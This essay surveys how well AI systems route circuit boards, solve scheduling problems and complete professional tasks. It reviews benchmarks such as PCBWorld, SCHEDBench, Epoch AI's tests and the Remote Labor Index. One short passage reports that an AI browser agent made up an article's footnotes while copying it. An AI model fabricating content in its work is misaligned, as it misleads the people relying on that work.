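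A program called TopoR ran for about an hour and completed every connection without breaking a rule. The router built into DipTrace, a design package, took ten minutes and missed two connections, which the designer added in another five minutes. ELECTRA missed 12 connections on its default settings and still missed four after a longer run. One of the four was easy to add, but the other three were in corners that earlier traces had closed off, as B blocked A in the example above, and completing them would have taken hours of rework. FreeRouting, an open-source program, ran all night and produced hundreds of rule violations, though the designer suspected that a bad version or a wrong setting was the cause.

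The designer sent the TopoR layout to a factory, and the finished boards worked perfectly. So a machine could already route this board in 2017, and TopoR was a conventional program that did not learn from examples or practice. This weakens the example when it is paired with AlphaGo's victory. But it was only one board, and the designer admitted lacking the skill and time to reach the quality they wanted, so TopoR's layout did not have to be better than a professional's.

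The article also predicted that a router that taught itself, as the best Go programs had, would soon outperform people on every board. In November 2019, the company InstaDeep launched what it called the first purely AI-powered router. The designer submitted the same board and got back a partial route and a promise of better results after a bug fix.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

The best-known attempt to apply such learning methods to layout was on computer chips. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that they had trained a program to arrange the large blocks of a chip using reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through rewards for its own attempts. The program finished in under six hours, and they judged its layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

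In a 2023 critique, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov argued that older methods gave equal or better layouts in less time, that the program had benefited from starting positions supplied by commercial software, and that outsiders could not check results from Google's private designs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the unsuccessful attempts to reproduce their work had skipped the program's preliminary training and used far less computing power. They added that Google had used the method for several generations of its AI chips. That use is good evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't settle how the method compares with a well-tuned conventional program, which was Markov's main point.

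### Two tests on the same boards

Circuit boards had nothing comparable until 2026, when Song and colleagues at LG AI Research published PCBWorld. It lets an AI agent operate KiCad one command at a time, such as choosing a net, drawing a trace to a point or adding a via. KiCad carries out each command and reports any rule violations. The tests used 128 computer-generated boards, 99 small real ones with 6 to 31 pads each, and ten medium real ones with up to 100 pads. The real boards came from open-source projects, and each had a human layout that passed the rule check, so all of them could be routed. To pass, a system had to produce a board with no rule violations.

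In the July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general language model with no special training in routing, passed 42% of the small boards and none of the medium ones on a single attempt. Counting the best of five attempts, it passed 65% of the small boards and still none of the medium ones. Freerouting, the program that had failed badly in 2017, passed 75% of the small boards and 64% of the medium ones on a single attempt, and it was far quicker. The best result on the small boards, 81%, came from a small neural network that Song and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning only on computer-generated boards, but it passed only 22% of the medium ones.

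GPT-5.4 depended heavily on seeing the effect of each command. When it had to write all its commands in advance, its best-of-five score on the small boards fell from 65% to 19%, and when it wrote the copper directly into a board file, it scored 2%. Song and colleagues also tested older learning methods that move one square at a time. These did well on coarse grids, but one collapsed on a 100-by-100 grid and another on a 200-by-200 grid, because a single trace then takes so many moves that the program can't determine which ones mattered. A Go board is far smaller than either grid, which may partly explain why methods that worked on Go did not transfer easily.

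In November Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PCBRouteAgent*, reported much better results on the same boards. Their system divides the work differently:

1. Ordinary code works out which pads to join, puts the shorter nets first, and marks out a loose rectangular corridor for each connection. If a trace has to change layer, the code also marks a small area for the via.
2. KiCad's own router tries to draw each trace inside its corridor, pushing other traces aside or going round them.
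3. When that fails, the code tries a limited number of detours. If none works, it removes the attempt and records where the trace stopped and what was in the way.
4. A language model reads these records together with pictures of the board. It then changes the corridors, via areas or order for the failed connections, and the process repeats up to a fixed limit.

Lee's method leaves open which connections to retry, where, and in what order. The language model makes these choices and does not draw any traces itself.

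PCBRouteAgent's best scores were 94.9% on small boards, 100% on medium boards and 40% on large boards. They came from Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than GPT-5.4, so any difference from the July figures could come from the model, the harness (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) or both. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in both harnesses. They also ran their own system with the language model switched off. The table shows the share of boards that each combination completed without rule violations.

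| Test boards | Best earlier router | PCBWorld, GPT-5.4 | PCBWorld, Haiku 5.5 | PCBRouteAgent, no language model | PCBRouteAgent, Haiku 5.5 | PCBRouteAgent, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 computer-generated | 100% | 88% | 63.3% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 99 small real | 81% | 42% | 34.3% | 53.5% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 10 medium real | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 10 large real | 30% | not tested | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% |

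On small boards, the harness made most of the difference. It raised Haiku from 34.3% to 92.9%, and replacing Haiku with Opus added only two points. The model mattered more on large boards, where Opus completed four and Haiku completed one. Without a language model, the harness completed no medium or large boards, so the new planning code doesn't explain all of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the language model with a conventional program that revises the plan, or with a general-purpose agent that has the same tools, so one of those might do as well.

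Running the new system on all 247 boards with Haiku also took 172 calls to the model and cost $4.77, compared with 22,529 calls and $20.72 in PCBWorld, where the model had to choose every step.

The evidence on larger boards is thin. The test had only ten large boards, so the lead of 40% over 30% is a difference of one board. The score on medium boards includes reruns after the model failed to give a usable response, and automatic tidying of trace angles. All the medium and large test boards had two layers, while PCBWorld's wider collection has large boards with up to eight. People were still well ahead on the large boards, where the original human layouts passed on nine of the ten.

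One failure resembles the small example with nets A and B. On a large board, PCBRouteAgent completed 70 of 83 connections. It routed power to a sensor before two of the sensor's signal lines, which left no room for those lines to reach it. The repair step removed the unfinished signal traces but kept the power trace blocking them. The human layout completed all 83 connections using different paths and layers.

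### Boards that pass the check and may not work

Another of PCBRouteAgent's layouts shows that following the design rules doesn't guarantee a working board. The system completed all 55 connections on a medium board with a USB port and broke no rules. But it routed the two USB data lines separately, with lengths of 34.03 mm and 36.49 mm. In the human layout they ran side by side, and each measured 30.25 mm. The planner's input included the width and spacing for each net, but not the fact that these two were a pair.

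This board might well work anyway, though the missing symmetry could let in interference. It uses a slow version of USB in which one bit lasts about 83 nanoseconds, and a signal covers the extra 2.46 mm in roughly a five-thousandth of that time. On a modern link running at ten billion bits a second, the same mismatch would take up about a sixth of a bit. Whether the layout is acceptable depends on what the signal is for, and the design-rule check in this test had no information about that.

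The cause is probably not ignorance of the principle. *PCB-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains about 3,700 questions on placing and routing components, including one on how long the two traces of a differential pair should be. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the 2025 models tested, chose the right option on 99% of general routing questions and 92% of detailed ones. Each question has five options, and no model had to route anything. Some of the source material also came from commercial AI models, which may have made the questions easier for similar models. High scores on PCB-Bench are therefore poor evidence about routing, but they show that language models could state many of the unstated constraints more than a year ago. An engineer also has to notice when a constraint applies and then find room for it on the board.

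*EDA Bench* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, tests whether circuit boards designed by AI would work. An AI agent receives a written description and must produce a complete KiCad project, including the schematic and the routed board. A program then simulates electrical signals at the board's connectors and compares its behaviour with what the task requires. The 35 tasks come from public hardware projects and range from simple adapters to dense carrier boards for small computers. The original human designs all scored 100%, and deliberately broken versions scored at most 15%.

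The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 4.58% in May 2026. It produced files the grader could open for 21 of the 35 tasks. At a lower setting, the same model produced such files for all 35 but scored 2.79%. Typical boards had sensibly labeled connectors whose pads weren't connected to anything, pins in the wrong order, or chips without power. The agents scored this low even though they could search the web, where the original designs were available. Without web access, GPT-5.5 produced no files the grader could open.

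A score below 5% may be less bad than it sounds, because a single serious fault, such as a short circuit, sharply limits a board's mark however good the rest is. EDA Bench also tests far more than routing, and many of the faults come from the circuit design. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested circuit design separately in March. It gave models a list of requirements and the data sheets for the components, then simulated the circuits they produced. The best model passed 8.15%. A low score on EDA Bench is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could route a good circuit that somebody else had designed, and better evidence about whether it could do a board designer's whole job.

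### OpenAI's demonstration

In September OpenAI released a video in which its new model, GPT-6 Astra, laid out a board in KiCad. Some viewers took this to mean that AI could now do the whole job. According to Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026), the clip condenses a run of just under three minutes into 15 seconds, and OpenAI described the model as turning a schematic into a "manufacturable PCB". Astra placed the components as well as routing the connections between them. Neither PCBWorld nor PCBRouteAgent attempts placement.

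It was a large step for a model that operates ordinary design software through the screen. In June, Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* had tested a leading computer-use agent on 25 tasks in KiCad's schematic editor, which is easier to work in than the board layout. The agent completed four, each a change to one component in an existing diagram. It completed none of the 16 tasks that required building a circuit from scratch.

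But the video shows only one board. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes electrical engineering among several examples of computer use and notes that the clips are edited excerpts. OpenAI published no success rate for circuit boards and no measurements from a finished one. "Manufacturable" means that a factory can make the board, which implies that it follows the design rules but not that it works.

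The most quoted independent result was Astra's score of 69.3%, give or take ten points, on EEBench, about the same as Claude Opus 5's. Quilter objects that EEBench doesn't test layout. EEBench has 13 tasks in analogue and digital circuit design, which it checks by simulation, and 35% of the mark depends on the cost of the parts. Its developer, atopile, sells a tool for designing boards in code, and so has an interest in showing that AI agents can design circuits that way. EEBench and EDA Bench test different tasks, so the gap between Astra's score and GPT-5.5's 4.58% on EDA Bench doesn't measure four months of progress.

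Quilter also has a commercial interest in the question. It sells AI software for board layout, and its article argues that general language models are badly suited to the work and that a system like its own is needed. Some of its points are still sound. Engineers learned long ago to distrust a router's completion rate, since a fully connected board can have poor signals. Placement and routing also depend on each other, because the only way to tell whether a placement is good is to try routing it. And companies keep their best boards and the records of what went wrong on earlier versions private, so a model has few professional examples to learn from.

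Quilter also argued that language models are weak at spatial reasoning and have no good way to learn how an early choice affects a later one. PCBRouteAgent is partial evidence against that. Two months after the article appeared, a language model's changes to the routing plan raised the number of completed medium boards from zero to all ten. But KiCad's router did the detailed geometry, which fits Quilter's concession that a general model might succeed by directing specialised tools. The November tests also did not cover placement, because every component was already in position.

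AI has laid out some boards that work. Quilter's software placed and routed an eight-layer motherboard that can run Linux, and the company had it built without a second round of design. Quilter's article also mentions an engineer who made three modest boards with a language model, all of which worked the first time. These are individual successes, reported without a count of failures. By November 2026, AI could usually produce fully connected boards that broke no design rules when the board was small or medium-sized, had two layers and had its components already placed. It succeeded on a minority of large boards. No test has shown a high success rate for producing boards that work.

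People also kept the work because automating it would save little money. Li and colleagues put the labour cost of board design at $0.20 to $0.50 per pin, or $100 to $250 for a board with 500 pins. A faulty production run can easily cost more than that, and the fault may not appear until customers have the boards. A company could therefore reasonably keep paying an engineer to route or check its boards even after a machine could get them right most of the time. As with MYCIN, the fact that people kept doing the work is weak evidence of what machines can't do.

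### What is left of the example

The claim that AI cannot route a circuit board was already doubtful for simple boards in 2017, and it is now wrong for small and medium two-layer boards. A forecaster could have mistaken the 0% on medium boards in July's PCBWorld results for a limit of language models. A small model that also scored 0% on those boards completed eight of the ten once it had a better harness.

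The success does not prove much about general capability either. Zhang and colleagues divided the problem into stages that suit routing, wrote code for most of them and relied on a router that KiCad's developers had built over years. Much of the skill is in that design, as it was with R1. Unlike R1, Opus 5.5 is an off-the-shelf model that people also use for law, accounts and programming, so the result is some evidence of breadth, but less than if the model had worked out how to divide up the job itself.

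Sceptics can still argue that AI does not yet design boards that reliably work. Engineers were complaining about boards that were fully connected but electrically poor well before language models existed, so this stricter standard is not new, though critics may call it another case of the AI effect. But sceptics who meant working boards all along should have said so, because the original comparison with Go was about finding paths through a crowded space, which is where AI has advanced most.

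The narrower claim should also be dated, because EDA Bench tested GPT-5.5 in May, four months before Astra's launch. The benchmark's tasks and grading program are public, so newer models can be tested the same way. If a newer model, working in KiCad from a written description, still produced boards that mostly failed in simulation, that would be stronger evidence for the argument than routing ever was. A high score would remove most of the support that circuit board design still gives the argument.

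## Which parts of scheduling have been automated?

Computers have been good at scheduling for decades, as long as someone first writes down every rule the schedule has to follow. Two other kinds of scheduling have been harder to automate, namely keeping a hospital rota or factory plan workable when people fall ill and machines break down, and arranging meetings between people who haven't said exactly what they want. A forecaster who hears that AI "can't do scheduling" needs to know which of these jobs it failed at, because they test very different abilities.

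### Two jobs and two machines

Suppose a workshop has two jobs to finish. Job A needs machine 1 for 3 hours and then machine 2 for 2 hours. Job B needs machine 1 for 2 hours and then machine 2 for 4 hours. Each machine works on one job at a time, without interruption. The planner wants to finish both jobs as early as possible.

| Plan | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with B | B from 0 to 2, A from 2 to 5 | B from 2 to 6, A from 6 to 8 | Hour 8 |
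| Start with A | A from 0 to 3, B from 3 to 5 | A from 3 to 5, B from 5 to 9 | Hour 9 |

The jobs could also swap places between the machines, but both plans of that kind take 11 hours. Starting with B is therefore best.

Now suppose that only one person can run job A on machine 2, and that person leaves at hour 7. The 8-hour plan fails, because A would still have an hour to go. The 9-hour plan finishes A at hour 5 and becomes the best one available. (If machine 2 could pause B for two hours, the workshop could still finish both jobs by hour 8, so even the rule about interruptions matters.)

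A computer given only the original description would choose the 8-hour plan, which is the right answer to the problem as described. More searching wouldn't help, because the description doesn't say when the operator goes home. Somebody has to know that unstated constraint, just as somebody has to know to keep a circuit board's two USB traces together.

### When the rules are complete

Researchers call this kind of puzzle a job shop problem. The workshop has only four plans to compare, but one well-known test problem has 100 jobs that each visit 1,000 machines. The number of ways to order the jobs on all those machines has about 158,000 digits. Nobody can check that many plans one by one, so companies use programs called solvers. A solver takes a list of rules and a goal, eliminates large groups of plans at once and keeps improving the best plan it has found.

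Airlines automated crew scheduling early. A crew's trip is a chain of flights that starts and ends at the crew's home airport and meets the rules on rest and working hours. The software picks a set of trips that covers every flight at the lowest cost, and a large airline can have billions of possible trips. American Airlines reported in 1991 that its crew-planning software was saving more than $20 million a year.

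More recently, language models have started to write scheduling programs. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to write many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. Google used it to improve the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and no other job can then use them. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing machines that recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. That is a large amount of computing, and Google's engineers had already been tuning the scheduler for years. Google could test each version in a simulator using records of past workloads, so AlphaEvolve did not have to work out what people wanted.

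In November 2026 Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, reported that a language model could beat commercial solvers at their own work. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the problem with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, and let it write and run code without human help. Its first four programs started from a valid schedule and tried to shorten it, and they made almost no progress. After 42 minutes it changed its approach:

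1. Choose a target finishing time.
2. Work out how late each step of each job could start and still meet the target.
3. Place the steps within those limits, even if some of them clash on a machine.
4. Move steps earlier or later until no clashes remain, then lower the target and repeat.

In the workshop, a target of 8 hours leaves A with 3 hours of slack and B with 2, which is enough to keep them apart on both machines. A target of 7 hours doesn't leave enough. The method suited the large problem because the machines there were idle about 90% of the time, so a clashing step could usually be moved to a time when its machine was free.

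The session took 102 minutes and cost about $10. In half an hour on 16 processor cores, the resulting program produced a schedule within 0.6% of the shortest possible length. On the same computer, two commercial solvers, Hexaly and IBM's CP Optimizer, produced schedules 3.3% and 4.0% above that minimum. Without any changes, the program also beat the best known schedules for the other nine problems of that size.

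This was partly a comparison between a specialist program and general-purpose ones on their default settings. When Albrecht and colleagues added robots that carry jobs between machines, a program written by Claude beat the best valid published results on seven of ten problems where the robots were the bottleneck. On 21 others, where the machines were the bottleneck, a method based on CP Optimizer did better on 20 and tied on one. Results also varied a lot between sessions. Of 16 attempts at the large job shop, one produced no schedule and the rest ended between 0.9% and 6.1% above the theoretical minimum. Albrecht and colleagues also warn that real factories are less regular than test problems and have additional constraints.

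A general-purpose model worked out a suitable method by itself, which the models that routed circuit boards did not have to do. If such a model produces an unusable rota, the obvious explanation is no longer that it cannot search through possible schedules.

### From a description to a schedule

Managers describe rotas in words, so somebody has to turn the description into rules before a solver can start. A language model can either write the schedule directly or write a program that calls a solver.

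*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems in English, including job shops, nurse rotas and university timetables. The models had to write out the schedule directly, without tools or visible working. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first, with 55.9% of its schedules breaking no rules, compared with an average of 15.2% for all the models.

A schedule can obey every rule and still be poor. For example, the workshop could run one step at a time and finish after 11 hours. Half of GPT-5.5's valid schedules were within 10.5% of the best known result, but some were so bad that the average gap was about 740%.

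Sharma and Sharma also had nine of the models write solver programs for 470 of the problems. GPT-5.5 was not one of the nine, but its direct results on the same problems are useful for comparison. The table shows the share of schedules that broke no rules.

| Problems | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, solver program | GPT-5.5, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 job shops | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 projects with one way to do each task | 0% | 13% | 20% |
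| 100 projects with several ways to do each task | 1% | 42% | 53% |
| 69 nurse rotas from a competition | 56.5% | 44.9% | 63.8% |
| 80 one-week nurse rotas | 0% | 0% | 91.2% |
| 21 university timetables | 0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| All 470 | 8.5% | 39.6% | 61.5% |

GPT-5.4 solved none of the job shops without writing programs and all of them when it wrote programs, but its competition rotas got slightly worse. One likely reason is that the job shops have three kinds of rule, while the competition rotas have 21. A solver does the search, but the model still has to state every rule correctly. The number of kinds of rule can't be the whole explanation, because the timetables have only seven and GPT-5.4 solved none of them. Six of the nine models did worse overall when they wrote programs, so access to a solver helps only a model that can use it well.

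The wording of a problem also affected the results. GPT-5.5 found valid schedules for 84% of the 470 problems when they were worded plainly. Its score fell to 61.5% when Sharma and Sharma shuffled the rules, renamed the jobs and paraphrased the sentences. Difficulty with searching can't alone explain that drop, because the underlying problems were the same.

These results go out of date quickly. The tested version of GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after the tested version of GPT-5.4 and scored far higher. Some of the gain may come from different default settings, which affect how much a model reasons before it answers. But GPT-5.4's score of zero on the job shops, like the 0% on medium circuit boards in July, did not reflect a limit of language models.

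*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) looked more closely at where such programs go wrong. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on six problems modelled on real industry. In one, a bottling line needed cleaning between certain drinks, and each batch had to go straight from filling to capping. In another, eight moulding machines shared three operators.

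When the models wrote a program straight from the description, it ran and found the right answer only 14.8% of the time. This rose to 59.3% when one agent worked out the rules and another, which could look up the solver's documentation, wrote the code. Most of the mistakes were coding errors, such as calls to functions that don't exist. After the researchers corrected those errors without changing the rules, nearly all the programs for the four simpler problems were right. But the models often got the rules wrong for the two hardest problems, both from an automated warehouse.

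The limit of three operators resembles the constraint that ruined the 8-hour plan in the workshop, and the models handled it well because the description included it. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues also scored only the first version of each program. A model that can run its code and fix the errors, as Claude did with the job shop, should lose fewer correct answers to coding mistakes.

A model that writes a program may still do some of the searching itself. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three openly available models to turn puzzles and planning problems into programs. In 85% of the attempts, the model started working out the answer itself before it wrote the program. Usually this only wasted effort, because the program then searched for the answer again. But 47 programs just printed the answer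 the model had already reached, including any mistakes.

In planning a day of meetings around a city, accuracy fell from 70% on the smallest third of the problems to 51% on the largest. Models sometimes worked out the schedule themselves instead of leaving it to the program they wrote. Hiding the names and times until the program ran stopped nearly all of this. The change raised one model's score on these problems from 66% to 82% when the model wrote in Python, though the average gain across models and tasks was too small to be sure of. Some of the failures on larger problems therefore came from how the model divided the work between itself and its program.

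### Keeping a plan workable

Suppose that two hours into the workshop's 9-hour plan, the planner learns that the operator has to go home at hour 4. Job A won't reach machine 2 until hour 3 and needs two hours there, so no order of the jobs will finish it before the operator leaves. The planner could ask the operator to stay an hour longer, find someone else, or finish A tomorrow and phone the customer. A solver can compare these choices if somebody lists them and puts a cost on each one, but much of the planner's job is finding out what the choices are.

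Software has helped with scheduling for a long time. In 1991 the US military used DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to plan the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. A plan could involve up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo. DART let planners change part of it and check within hours whether enough transport was available, which had taken weeks before. DARPA, the defence research agency that funded DART, later said that the tool alone had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI. But military planners still decided what to move and what could wait.

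Airlines have automated more of their scheduling, since they can write down many of the choices beforehand. Continental Airlines estimated that a program for reassigning crews after major disruptions saved it about $40 million in 2001.

In December 2022, a winter storm left Southwest Airlines crews and aircraft in the wrong cities, and the airline cancelled nearly 17,000 flights. Its crew software could not handle so many late changes, so staff went back to assigning crews by hand. According to the pilots' union, Southwest had also lost track of where many of its crews were, and some spent hours on the phone trying to report in. A faster solver would have helped with the number of changes, but it would still have needed to know which city each pilot was in to assign them correctly.

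The rotas in *SCHEDBench* and the factory problems of Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues don't test this work, because nothing changes after the model receives the description. A high score on either is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could run a ward's rota for a month. A hospital's decision to keep a human planner also doesn't show that AI lacks the ability, since the planner may be the only one who is told when an employee has to stay home with a sick child.

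### Arranging meetings

Finding a time when everybody is free is an easy search. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025) includes a typical test question, in which Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour on a Monday. Harold is free all day and Patrick has five commitments. The given answer is 9:30, but 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30 would also work. A good human assistant would also know whether Harold likes a quiet start to the day and whether Patrick minds giving up lunch.

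In the mid-2010s several companies tried to automate the whole scheduling conversation. Users of x.ai (no relation to Elon Musk's later company) or Clara copied an assistant into an email thread and left it to agree on a time. Facebook's M also handled other requests, such as buying gifts. *Could this become a longer term feature...out of necessity?* (JL, 2016) quotes a Bloomberg investigation by Ellen Huet, which listed all three among a wave of services that often depended on human workers, though many customers didn't know it. Facebook, at least, had announced that people supervised M.

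Big Medium's *the humans hiding behind the chatbots* quotes more of Huet's reporting. One worker sometimes spent 12 hours a day clicking and highlighting phrases, and described the frustration of customers "demanding something we couldn't provide". Gizmodo's *X.ai’s Virtual Assistants Were Just Real People* claims that the software did almost nothing. That is probably too harsh, because highlighting phrases suggests that people were checking how the software had read an email. But the workers' accounts do show that the service needed people to understand what customers meant, since comparing calendars would not have taken anyone 12 hours a day.

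Facebook closed M in January 2018. Bizzabo, an events software company, bought x.ai in 2021 and shut down its assistant the same year. By 2017, Clara was openly selling a combination of software and human help. Calendly, a much simpler product, was the one that spread, and investors valued it at $3 billion in 2021. It sends the other person a link to a list of free times and avoids the hard part, choosing a time, by leaving that to them.

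Language models have since removed much of the difficulty of reading the emails. Finding a meeting time was still hard for them in 2024, when the best models correctly answered only about half of the calendar questions in NATURAL PLAN, a planning test from Google DeepMind. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (April 2025) used another calendar test and found that models trained to reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, got at least 80% right. Models without that training stayed below 50%. They usually met most of the conditions but missed one or two, which is enough to spoil a meeting. The reasoning models had become much better at putting important meetings first, but this remained one of their weaker points.

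Newer tests are closer to the real job. In *CalBench* (2026), meetings arrive one at a time, the calendars are already filling up, and each AI agent can see only its own user's commitments. The agents have to reach agreement while moving as few existing meetings as possible. A task in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) requires an assistant to ask for missing information, because the people involved don't reveal all their constraints at once, and an assistant that doesn't ask can book the wrong time even if it searches the known options perfectly.

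Some designs leave these decisions to people. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that reads a request, checks everyone's Outlook calendar and books a Zoom call. If it finds a clash, it stops and reports the conflict. This limit is sensible for many offices, since moving the chief executive's meeting by mistake is worse than having to ask. But because the agent automates only the easy cases, its results are not evidence about the hard ones.

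*PEARL* (2026) deals with those hard cases, in which two invitations clash and an assistant has to decide which one to accept, postpone or decline. To choose well, it must infer the person's priorities from past decisions and notice when they change. Inferring priorities is now the main difficulty in arranging meetings, and a better solver would do little to help. It is also hard to test, because an examiner has to write down a person's preferences to mark the answers, and many real preferences come out only when somebody objects to a booking.

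A new human assistant doesn't know these preferences on the first day either. For a fair comparison, an AI assistant would need the same access to the calendar and inbox, permission to ask questions, and a few weeks of corrections. If it still booked calls during the school run after that, the failure would count heavily against it under Chollet's definition.

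## How well do current systems do professional work?

Circuit boards and rotas are two kinds of work out of thousands, and several organisations have put together broader collections of professional tasks. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed about two in five of the freelance projects in one collection at least as well as the professionals originally hired for them. But every model in Epoch AI's test that month, including Fable, fell short of the standard for Epoch's employees. Scores on other tests range from close to zero to above 70%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people chose the tasks and marked the answers.

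### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over three pieces of regular work to AI in February 2026. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and counted it as done only if the result was good enough to use, and none of the three met that standard.

One task was to rebuild a web page that lets readers experiment with an economic model with more than forty settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made a working page, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Another task was to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, using data Ho supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 left out some of the survey questions and all of the graphs. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback and still found so many small errors that rewriting the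 piece from scratch seemed easier.

The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter platform Substack, a dull job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a web browser, couldn't select the whole text, so it read the article one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

Ho also forecast when AI would succeed. He put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for the web page, 5% for the article and 10% for the copying. He expected the chance to reach 50% by late 2027 for the web page, around the turn of 2029 for the article and by mid-2028 for the copying.

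Epoch ran a larger test in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Its 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Epoch gave each of six models a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch marked the results against a rubric of the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet.

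In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, with work that met 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

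These figures exclude a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense for a test meant to track what AI can't yet do, but it also means "failed every task" was partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. If an organisation drops each task once AI can do it, the models it tests will keep failing the rest, however much they improve.

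Epoch published another round on 17 November. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Whether they did that task well enough therefore depends on whether Epoch would otherwise have used an employee or a contractor.

In the three weeks or so between the two rounds, Fable's average rose by 17 points and Astra's did not change. These results measure progress only if Epoch used the same tasks and marking both times, and the chart task shows that the set of tasks does change. The gap between the two models within the November round is more reliable evidence, since both were given the same test. The models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so a forecaster who knew only their index scores would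 not have expected such a large difference in their work.

Eleven tasks from one research group, Epoch, are a small and unusual sample of professional work. But Epoch knows what it would accept from an employee and has a practical reason to be honest about it.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, spanning 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the hiring site Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) puts the median working time at 11.5 hours per project. The average is close to 29 hours because some projects took far longer.

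Human judges compare each AI result with the freelancer's work, as a reasonable client would. The main measure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Judges would sometimes rate a second freelancer's work below the first's, so a competent human would probably score below 100%.

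When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% (Import AI, 2026). Anthropic published the next figures in November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports them as 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and, for Anthropic's own models, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

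The agents' working conditions improved along with the models. In 2025 each agent had one hour per project on a computer with little of the relevant software installed, although an average project took a freelancer several days. By July agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and more than 30 professional programs, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The setup also included a second AI agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

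This is a change in elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, so some of the rise from 4% to 16% must come from the harness. But the earliest scores probably didn't understate the models' ability by much, because the testers had already extended the time limit and added software when they ran Claude Opus 4.5, and it still scored only about 4%.

Fable 5 led in July, but it could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50, because Fable's developer charges more for the same amount of text. American export controls also interrupted the run, and judges saw only 218 of the 240 projects. Counting all 22 missing projects as failures would lower Fable's score to 14.6%, still well above the other two models' scores.

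### Tasks that experts wrote

For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals to invent realistic tasks, which is quicker than collecting finished projects. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. One task is to prepare a medical equipment supplier's price quotation, and another is to write a private investigator's report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

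APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, focuses on investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It has 480 tasks that each take an expert about two hours, and an AI judge checks each answer against a rubric.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three benchmarks in February 2026, when the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. These scores come from models several versions behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but they are still useful for comparing the tests because they date from the same month.

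| Test | Source of the tasks | Grader and standard | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
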